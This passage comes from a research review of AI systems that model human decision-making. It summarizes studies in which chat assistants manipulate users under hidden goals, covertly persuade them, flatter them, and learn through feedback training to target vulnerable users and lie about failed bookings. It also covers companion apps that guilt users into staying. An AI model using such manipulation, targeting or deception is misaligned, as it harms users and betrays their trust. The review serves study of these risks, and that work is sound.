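People mostly gave no sign of noticing that the explanations had been altered, and rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. But in the harmful version of the toxicity task, they trusted the AI system significantly less than people who saw LIME explanations did. Li and Yin inferred all this from general ratings and didn't ask participants whether they suspected that someone had altered the explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) similarly found that users reported nearly the same trust whether an explanation was ordinary or designed to mislead.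 They reported trusting wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers.

Li and Yin's program built its explanations from random starting numbers, without access to the AI system, so even the ones that improved people's decisions did not describe how the system had reached its prediction. Participants who cared only about being right, which could earn them a $1 bonus, would probably have been glad of the help, but a judge who has to justify a decision to a defendant might not be. Steering people with the harmful explanations is not exploitation in the usual sense, because if these had been real decisions, the people judged unfairly would have been harmed, not the person who was steered.

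### From penny games to ordinary decisions

These experiments show that steering is possible when a program has a lot of control and people have little reason to resist. Participants in the two-square task received 40 cents plus a cent for each reward, so switching sides more carefully might have earned them another five cents. Larger stakes would probably make some people more careful. But many everyday choices have stakes about as small. Few people think hard about whether to watch one more video, and a video app can influence that choice thousands of times.

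Having only two options also makes steering easier. The program in the two-square task controlled every reward people could find, and its training data came from the same task. A shop controls much less of what its customers experience, and customers can compare prices elsewhere. Oh and Gobet found that models trained on people's choices often lose their advantage in unfamiliar experiments. A feed or a mobile game is more like the laboratory task, because its operator decides what appears next and has records of how millions of people responded.

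In the trust game, people played ten rounds with an anonymous trustee. They could stop investing, but they couldn't look for a better partner or warn the next investor. A business that built trust and then stopped delivering would risk its reputation, although a fraudster who can keep changing names would risk less.

Outside the laboratory, subtle influences often have very little effect. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Maximilian Maier and others, which estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations. The two numbers are hard to compare, because a typical nudge might change one line on a form, whereas RaCaS responded to each person over 100 choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that their result is a lower bound, since they made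 several design choices arbitrarily and could improve them. That is plausible for the two-square task, but the result isn't evidence of what such a program would do elsewhere.

None of these programs could talk to people, either, and a chatbot that can argue and flatter has other means of influence.

### When people know what the program is for

The participants in the Choice Engineering Competition didn't know that a program was trying to influence them. People who know might resist, or they might cooperate if they share the program's goal. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Their team, mostly from Google DeepMind, also trained models to imitate people, let a program practice on those models and then tried the program on real groups. The whole project had 4,952 participants.

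In their game, a manager distributes up to 200 flowers from a shared field to four players. Each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest as money. The number returned then grows by 40%. If the manager hands out all 200 and the players return 143, the field recovers fully and the players keep a total of 57. Each player earns more in the short run by returning nothing, but if everyone does this, the field is empty and the game ends.

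When the manager gave everyone equal shares, the field usually collapsed. When the manager gave flowers in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing in one round got nothing from then on. Under the trained program, 65% of games lasted all 40 rounds, and 55% of those still had all four players. The players also earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule. When a player didn't contribute, the program typically withheld flowers from them for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring them back.

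In later experiments, Koster and colleagues told players that the manager aimed to help everyone make as much money as possible. The program still beat the proportional rule. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings under the program rose from the first game to the third, so its influence didn't depend on players being new to it. These results show that steering can work even when people are told its goal, if they share that goal, but they don't show what would happen if an investor in the trust game learned that the trustee was aiming only for profit.

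Koster and colleagues also studied the program's behavior and wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. If the field holds R flowers, each player receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's last return / everyone's last return), with w = (R/200)^22.

With 150 flowers in the field, w is about 0.002, so the shares depend almost entirely on what each player returned. With 190 flowers, w is 0.32, and the rule divides nearly a third of the flowers equally. Players received a plain description of this rule but only a statement of the trained program's goal. In the final comparison, a retrained version of the program earned players somewhat more money in total, but the simple rule divided the money more equally. Players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again.

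## Do chat assistants exploit predictable weaknesses, and what leads them to?

A chat assistant can steer people by talking to them. It might exploit them because the company that runs it has instructed it to, because its training rewarded exploitation, or because of a habit nobody intended. These causes can overlap, but they call for different remedies, since a company can quickly delete an instruction but has to notice a habit before training it away.

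An assistant can exploit people with generic appeals that require no knowledge of the customer, such as a warning that only two items are left in stock. Other appeals rely on a more detailed model of the customer, such as one that predicts they will give in after the third request. If most exploitation relies on generic appeals, more accurate human models may add little danger.

### When the operator asks for manipulation

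In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss made-up problems with GPT-4o. Some people chose between products, such as fitness trackers, and others between ways to handle an emotional difficulty, such as criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. One kind of harmful product looked cheap but had subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

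The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative assistant's hidden goal was to earn points. It got 100 if the person came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

| Change in the person's preferred option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
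|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, products | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the good option, products | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To the good option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues measure the size of these differences with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

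The hidden goal alone had an effect of 0.68 on changes to a harmful option, for both product and emotional problems. With tactics added, the effect was 0.64 for products and 0.67 for emotional problems. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Moves from one harmful option to another also counted as changes, so the percentages overstate how many people gave up a good choice. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody lost money by following bad advice.

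Both manipulative assistants received the person's scores on a short personality test and were told to reason about the person's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and about weaknesses linked to those personality traits. Even the assistant given a hidden goal but no list of tactics therefore had a human model, so the result doesn't establish that an assistant can manipulate people without understanding them. The result shows that a list of tactics adds little once a language model has a goal and a description of its target, perhaps because it has already learned such tactics from its training text. To measure what the human model contributed, researchers would need to test an assistant that had the goal but no information about the person and no instruction to look for weaknesses.

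The tactics may even have made people more suspicious. In the product problems, 28.9% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who faced the hidden goal alone.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Some people discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read one-sided information cards. One version of the assistant was given a covert goal, such as moving the person's money into the riskier of two funds, and told not to deceive. The other was also told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the second version's replies contained at least one manipulative cue,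 compared with 8.8% of the first version's.

Using over three times as many cues often made no difference to what people believed or did. On public policy, both assistants changed minds more often than the cards did, but neither did better than the other. On investments, the assistant that used more cues was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but not at reversing their views or getting them to invest a bonus. People's beliefs changed less when the assistant appealed to fear and guilt, but this doesn't prove that those appeals backfire, since the assistant may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

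### Does knowing the person help?

Akbulut and colleagues used generic cues and left highly personalized manipulation to future work. They note that earlier studies disagree about how much personalization adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and others (2025) found that personalization had only a small effect and that assistants persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts. Matz and others (2024) found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

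Part of the disagreement may come from what "personalized" means. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that most persuasion studies have the model tailor its answers to a person's opinions or demographic details. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes conservative is different from knowing that they stop comparing prices after the second shop. If tailoring to opinions or demographics has a small effect, that is little evidence about the effect of knowing a person's decision habits, which are closer to what the models of limited reasoning describe.

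Shopping experiments show how much a chatbot can influence people's choices without a detailed model of them. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the promoted books; anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

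| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's words mattered far more than where it put the books, and labels made little difference. The chatbot could adapt its pitch to what each reader said, but the experiment didn't vary how much it knew about each reader, so it can't show what effect a better model of people would have had.

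The chatbot steered people strongly, but whether it exploited them is less clear. The sponsored books were a random selection, so on average they were no worse than the others. When people could exchange their book for a dollar, about a third kept the book, and the share didn't differ significantly between the groups. After people learned which books the chatbot had promoted, about five percentage points fewer kept theirs. A real seller would promote whatever earned it the most, as with the phone plans, and the harm would depend on how much worse those products were for the buyer.

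People in that experiment had come to the chatbot to make the choice it was trying to influence. Covert persuasion is much harder when the topic has to come up by itself. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant covertly argued for eight weeks against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered an opening. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

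Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points. In the covert group, 40% of people never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. If those people's views didn't change, the average effect on everyone else was 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057. That is only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark evidently persuades less than a whole discussion.

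This assistant knew what each person thought about one policy, but not how they reasoned. Its weak results are reassuring about politics, which few people bring up with an assistant, but less so about shopping, money and health, where people ask for advice and so give a dishonest operator a chance to exploit them.

### When training rewards approval

An assistant can also learn to exploit people without being told to, if its training rewards it for winning their approval. Suppose 98% of users who ask about their drinking approve only of honest advice, and the other 2% approve only if the assistant encourages them to keep drinking. An assistant that is honest with everyone gets 98% approval, but one that can identify the 2% and encourages only them to keep drinking gets 100%, so training rewards it for learning to do that.

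Whether this pays depends on how accurate its human model is. Say that 90% of the vulnerable users tell the assistant it is the only one they can talk to. If just 1% of the other users also say this, encouraging everyone who says it produces an approval rate of

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 98.8%,

which beats honesty. But if 5% of the others say it, approval falls to 94.9%, and the assistant does best by being honest with everyone. A more accurate model of its users would give it a reason to harm the few who are easiest to mislead.

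Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this kind of targeting with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. The assistant learned to recognize those users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

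The assistant used clues about each person's character to target vulnerable users. In the main experiment, the users' background descriptions suggested that the vulnerable ones were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the assistant still learned to target them when the descriptions left this out. Its human model was therefore quite specific to each person, although it only had to predict which kind of answer that user would reward.

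The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a travel-booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the assistant that targeted 2% of users.

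No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful answers could win approval. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce targeting, but not how often they do. It also suggests that an assistant trained on feedback from its own users can learn which tricks work on which people. Feedback from paid raters can teach it only tricks that work on raters in general, because it usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer.

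### What laboratories have reported since

Training seems to have rewarded flattery in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

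By OpenAI's account, nobody there had asked for flattery, so it was an unintended result of a training reward. OpenAI said that the assistant's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse. It didn't report that the assistant had singled out vulnerable people, and an assistant needs hardly any model of people to praise everyone.

Anthropic has looked for related problems in its assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Most of the distortion came from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and it rarely invented falsehoods.

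In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were rated thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words, for instance by sending a message that didn't sound like them, and later regretted it. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for harm only when they notice it. These are correlations, and the people who rate conversations may differ from other users.

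Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard preference model, which scores answers as a reward model does, would teach the assistant such behavior. They wrote 360 prompts that invited it and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers got neither much better nor much worse when the model had more to pick from. This result is milder than the one Williams and colleagues found, but it means training with this model wouldn't correct the problem.

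User approval can't be the only source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared the example answers that three open models learned to imitate with the preference data that showed which answers people or other raters preferred. The preference data scored as clearly more flattering than the example answers for only one model, OLMo 3. A model might therefore still flatter users if its developer stopped training on preferences.

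Whether an answer matches the user's views is nonetheless among the best predictors of whether people prefer it, according to earlier work cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The paper also cites a test of 11 models, which in 48% of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Supporting the user's side requires information about which side that is, but not about how the user reasons.

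### Flattery and long goodbyes

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became less willing to repair it. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason. The effects weren't limited to especially vulnerable people. A company that judged its assistant by return visits would see flattery as an improvement. The designers of the video feed described by Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar mistake when they took longer viewing as a sign that users were happier.

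Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, seem to appeal more directly to people's weaknesses. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. GPT-4o played the users in short scripted chats, so the rates may differ in conversations with real people.

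The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six fixed replies. They were then free to leave.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
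| Grabs the person's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Replies that hinted at something left unsaid kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the more controlling replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In about three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. This is closer to exploitation than the book experiment, because the replies held people back after they had said what they wanted. But the extra time was short, averaging less than a minute and a half.

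The replies relied on a very simple model of people. Everyone in a group received the same sentence, and the most effective sentence depended only on people disliking an unexplained hint. A system that learned who responds to curiosity and who responds to guilt might keep people chatting longer, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test one.

Their audit also can't show why the apps behave this way. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so a company might have written the behavior into the app's instructions or trained a model to prolong conversations. A language model might also imitate clingy characters from fiction without anyone asking it to. The researchers think an app's purpose shapes its behavior, and the contrast with Flourish fits that view, but one exception isn't enough to establish the cause.

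### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had brought the first such suit by a state in June.

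The states are suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* that they want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups, that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards.

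These allegations are unproven, but some resemble published findings. OpenAI has acknowledged that one version of ChatGPT flattered people and reinforced negative emotions, and experiments have found that people trust flattering assistants more. Neither shows that ChatGPT caused the injuries the states describe.

The two sides also disagree about the cause. OpenAI described the flattery in its 2025 update as an unintended result of training, while the states say the company made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose. To prove intent, the states would probably need evidence of what OpenAI's employees knew and wanted, which tests of the chatbot can't provide. They wouldn't need to show that ChatGPT accurately models each user, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever people say can reinforce a delusion without predicting how they reason.

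## When does allowing for people's limits make them better off?

A system that predicts people's mistakes can also compensate for them. Researchers have tried this in joint tasks, choices between complicated options, expert advice, patrol planning and aids for poor memory. A good result can be credited to the human model only if the system also beats one with a cruder human model or none at all. Otherwise, the gain might come from something simpler, such as giving people more information.

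### Cooking with someone who makes mistakes

In a zero-sum game, a program can safely assume that its opponent is perfect. If it plays an equilibrium strategy, the opponent's mistakes can't lower its average winnings. In a joint task, one partner's mistakes cost both of them. Suppose plan A pays each partner 8 points if the person does their part and 1 if they don't, while plan B pays each of them 5 whatever the person does. A program that assumes a perfect partner will always pick A. If the person does their part with probability p, plan A is worth

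8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p,

which is more than 5 only if p is above 57%. With someone who does their part half the time, picking A costs each partner half a point on average.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers trained some programs only with other programs, including copies of themselves (self-play). They trained another program with a small neural network that had learned to imitate people from half of the 12 to 17 games that pairs of people had played in each kitchen.

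Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of program. The program trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The others had picked up habits that suited only partners like themselves. One used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, some of these programs relied on everyone walking the same way round, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

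Carroll and colleagues suspect that their program did worse in two kitchens because its model of people was poor there. They also found that a slightly wrong model can cause serious problems for a program that relies heavily on it. In simulation, a program that planned its moves by searching ahead did well when it knew exactly how its partner would behave. When it planned with one model of people but its partner followed another, it got stuck in loops and did much worse. The two models had learned to imitate people from different halves of the same set of games, so they were probably more like each other than either was like a real person.

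### Do such programs need human data?

Carroll and colleagues also considered the explanation that the imitation might have helped only because it was less predictable than a copy of the program, so the program practiced in more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety matters a great deal.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train 32 programs separately on a cooking game. They saved three versions of each: a beginner that acted at random, a half-trained player and an expert. They then trained a new program to work with all 96. In a study, 114 people delivered more soups with this program than with any other program tested, including one trained with a model that imitated human players. They also preferred it as a partner.

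The less skilled practice partners were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in simulated games when the practice partners included beginners and half-trained cooks, and when they did not.

| Test partner | Practiced with all skill levels | Practiced with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New cooks of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Cook that acts at random | 8.6 | 1.0 |

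Leaving them out also lowered scores with real people. So the winning program did allow for human limits, but its human model was very crude. In effect, it assumed that partners have different habits and that some have very little skill.

The rival's imitation of people had learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, so this experiment doesn't show that human data are useless. Such imitations also tend to be too narrow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared them with the original players in three kitchens and found that they reproduced only part of the range of human play. A program that practices with an imitation of one typical person may therefore be unprepared for most real people.

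Human data proved more useful in a harder kitchen. For *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed one where cooks could make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. Of the existing methods they tested there with 80 people, training with an imitation of people worked best, ahead of three that used varied simulated partners. One of those three never learned to use tomatoes, so practice with its simulated partners could not have prepared a program for someone making tomato soup.

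Liang and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They trained a network to describe each partner's style as a short list of numbers, so they could create new partners by choosing new numbers. The network learned mostly from simulated cooks, and they used a few dozen human games to identify the styles most like people's. A program that practiced with these partners scored 43% higher than the best existing method in the two-soup kitchen and 60% higher in another difficult one.

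Varying the kitchens can also help. Carroll and colleagues had speculated that self-play might work with people if a program had to cope with many layouts, because a habit that suits only one kitchen would be useless. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their program practiced only with itself, but in a vast number of computer-generated kitchens. When paired with real people, it scored higher than programs that had practiced with varied partners in a single kitchen.

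In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a program with a variety of both partners and kitchens. It beat five other programs in games with 73 people, although it had never practiced in the two test kitchens and four of the others had. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. But none of the six programs had learned from human data, so the result doesn't show whether such data would still help.

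### Showing people the right facts

People also choose badly when comparing the options takes too much effort. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) proposes a method for choosing nudges that assumes people weigh the benefit of considering another fact against the effort it takes. The method looks for changes that would help people choose better with the limited effort they make. *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023) develops the idea into a general framework for predicting how the presentation of a choice affects people.

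Suppose someone is choosing between two insurance policies, and one has a fee in the small print. Knowing the fee would improve their choice by V points on average, but finding it takes effort worth c points. If V is more than c, they will look for it, and showing it to them saves c. If V is less than c, they won't bother, and showing it to them gains V. Either way,

benefit of showing the fee = the smaller of V and c.

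If knowing the fee improves a person's choice by 1.5 points and finding it takes 2 points of effort, showing it is worth 1.5 points. A fact that is easy to find, or that would hardly affect the choice, isn't worth much space on the screen. A designer who assumes that thinking takes no effort would conclude that there is no point in showing people anything they could find themselves.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports results from human experiments on this framework and compares them with language models' choices. People chose between baskets of prizes shown in a table, with a column for each basket and a row for each kind of prize. The values were hidden, and people paid to uncover them one at a time. Their score was the value of their chosen basket minus what they had paid.

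In one experiment, people could see six values from the start. They averaged 163 points when the six were chosen at random and 175 when a model of human thinking chose them. With a simple rule that showed three random values and the three most extreme ones, they averaged 170. The simple rule therefore achieved more than half of the 12-point gain without modeling how people think.

Language models benefited too, though most of them searched the table quite differently from people. GPT-5 averaged 172 points with the random values, 177 with the simple rule and 180 with the values picked for humans. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing facts that would help almost any chooser. Cherep and colleagues also tried fitting the nudges to the language models' own behavior, but for the stronger reasoning models they found it hard to improve on the nudges designed for people.

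The table shows how ordinary nudges affected people's average scores.

| Nudge | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket, chosen by a simple rule | 161 | 175 |
| Random suggestion before the first choice | 171 | 171 |
| Random suggestion after the first choice | 171 | 174 |
| One row highlighted | 168 | 175 |

People took the default 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the same kind of basket when it wasn't the default. They gained because the rule tended to pick good baskets. The random suggestions contained no useful information, and people who received them gained little or nothing. Highlighting a row affected where people looked first. Even when another row would have told them more, 57% started with the highlighted one. A shop could presumably draw attention to its most profitable product in the same way.

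### How sure should an adviser sound?

An AI system that gives advice often displays its confidence. The system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people can do better when the system exaggerates its confidence. They trained a model of how people take up advice on data from thousands of interactions, then used that model to decide what confidence to display. In four tasks with hundreds of participants, the adjusted display improved people's final answers, as measured by both accuracy and confidence.

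The method works by correcting for people's reluctance to take good advice. Suppose a person and a system disagree about a yes-or-no question, and the system is right in 80% of such cases. If the person switches to its answer 40% of the time, they end up right

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

of the time. If a display of 95% confidence persuades them to switch 70% of the time, this rises to 62%. But if the system is right in only 30% of disagreements, the same display lowers their accuracy from 54% to 42%. Exaggeration helps only when people trust the system less than they should, so the designer needs to know both how people respond to advice and how often it is right.

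The person sees a false confidence score. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) argues that accurate scores can help people judge when to rely on a system and make better decisions. Someone who found out that 95% meant 80% would have good reason to doubt every later score. Li and Yin's explanations were helpful, but they misrepresented the system in a similar way.

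Telling people how often the system has been right when they disagreed with it is an honest way to address the same reluctance. If that worked as well as the exaggerated display, there would be no reason to mislead anyone.

### Patrols that anticipate errors

Security planners model people they don't intend to help, such as smugglers and poachers. An accurate model leaves those people worse off and benefits the port workers or wild animals that the patrols are meant to protect. An inaccurate model harms the workers or animals.

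Suppose one patrol guards a river and a hill. A poacher who avoids the patrol takes animals worth 4 points at the river or 2 at the hill, and one who meets it takes nothing. Against a perfectly rational poacher, the best plan is to guard the river two-thirds of the time, so that the poacher averages 1.33 points at either site. A quantal poacher would then go to each site half the time, and shifting some guarding from the hill to the river would save more at the river than it lost at the hill. With a precision (λ) of 1, the best plan is to guard the river about 72% of the time.

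This lowers the average loss from 1.33 to 1.31, or about 2%. If the poacher is perfectly rational, they will always go to the hill, and the loss will be 1.44. The gain can be much larger in games where the two sides value targets differently, as Rahman and colleagues' simulated networks showed, but it isn't guaranteed.

Milec and colleagues cite several experiments in which quantal response predicted people's behavior well, including 2012 work on security games by Rong Yang, Fernando Ordóñez and Milind Tambe. For real-world use, they cite 2017 work by Fei Fang and others on a program for planning anti-poaching patrols. Experiments with volunteers are useful evidence about human error in general, but less direct evidence about poachers, who know the terrain and risk prison.

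Field results are hard to interpret. PROTECT's apparent success in Boston had more than one possible cause. With a better patrol plan against poaching, rangers could find more snares because they look in the right places, or fewer because poachers stay away. The number of snares found therefore can't show on its own whether a plan is working. A stronger test would randomly assign parts of a park to the old and new plans and track how many animals survive in each.

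### Helping people who forget

An assistant can also model the cause of a person's mistakes. *More Than Irrational* describes an assistant that works out how forgetful a user is by watching what they do. In its test task, a simulated user can look at an object in a room, then walks along a hallway and has to turn toward the matching object at the end. At each step, each remembered sighting of the object has a probability θ of vanishing. A single sighting therefore lasts n steps with probability

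(1 − θ)ⁿ.

The chance of remembering a sighting for three steps is 73% if θ is 0.1, but only 22% if θ is 0.4. When θ is 0.4, a user who looks three times has about a 52% chance of remembering at least one sighting. Lingering in the room is therefore a sensible response to a poor memory, though it may look like a waste of time. The simulated users learned to linger when θ was 0.4. At 0.7 they went back to check after forgetting, and at 1 they guessed without looking.

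The assistant can estimate θ from such behavior. Suppose users with a poor memory go back to check on 50% of trips and users with a good memory on 5%, and the assistant starts with a 50% probability that this user's memory is poor. After seeing the user go back once, it should raise that probability to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or 91%. In the simulations, the estimate's average error fell by 90% within 45 steps.

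The assistant could remind users of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It learned to leave users alone if θ was 0.3 or less and to give moderately forgetful users more reminders, usually just before they had to turn. Users with a θ of 0.9 or more would forget a reminder almost at once, so it gave them more direct instructions. A reminder corrects a false belief and leaves the decision to the user, so it is less open to the charge of paternalism than an instruction.

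These results come only from simulated users, whose memories failed in exactly the way the assistant assumed. The main experiment also didn't compare the assistant with a simpler one that reminds everybody. If a picture of the object could stay on the screen, the user wouldn't need to remember it and the assistant wouldn't need to estimate anything. Inferring a person's limits is more useful when helping everyone would do harm, for example by distracting them.

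Some evidence from games with real people suggests that a program can infer a partner's skill as they work together. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the internal state of their cooking program whether a simulated partner was a beginner or an expert, with increasing accuracy as the game went on. When they applied the same test to games with people, the players rated most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the match was loose. In at least one situation, the program adapted to the skill of its simulated partners. It put its onion in the nearest pot when working with an expert, relying on the partner to add another, but with a beginner it more often used the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get made.

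### When the goal is already known

The researchers in these experiments decided in advance that success meant more soup, more points, a correct answer or the right turn. The designers of the fairness program in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game also chose its goal. None of these systems had to work out whether a person's choice was a mistake or a preference, which is one of the hardest parts of helping someone. The results support using models of people to help them reach a known goal, but they provide much less evidence about systems that have to infer the goal from people's behavior.

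When the goal is known, a detailed model of people seems most useful if they can do the task in many ways and misjudging them leads to much worse results, as in the two-soup kitchen. It adds less when the same information would help nearly everyone, as with the prize baskets.

Even in the cooking game, the score doesn't capture everything people care about. Liang and colleagues point out that people can make up for a poor partner by doing the work themselves, so a team can score well while the human is frustrated. They therefore also asked people to rate their partners. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed goal and may produce poor partners if that goal doesn't match how people approach the task. Someone learning to cook, for example, might prefer to make one soup without help, even if the program could have delivered three in the same time.

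## What protects people from a system that predicts them better than they predict it?

The designers of the cooking programs wanted the people who played with them to do well. Someone buying a phone plan or scrolling through a feed can't count on that. Even if the system predicts them better than they predict it, they may notice that something is wrong and walk away. Designers and lawmakers can also limit what the system does with its predictions.

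### Noticing that something doesn't fit

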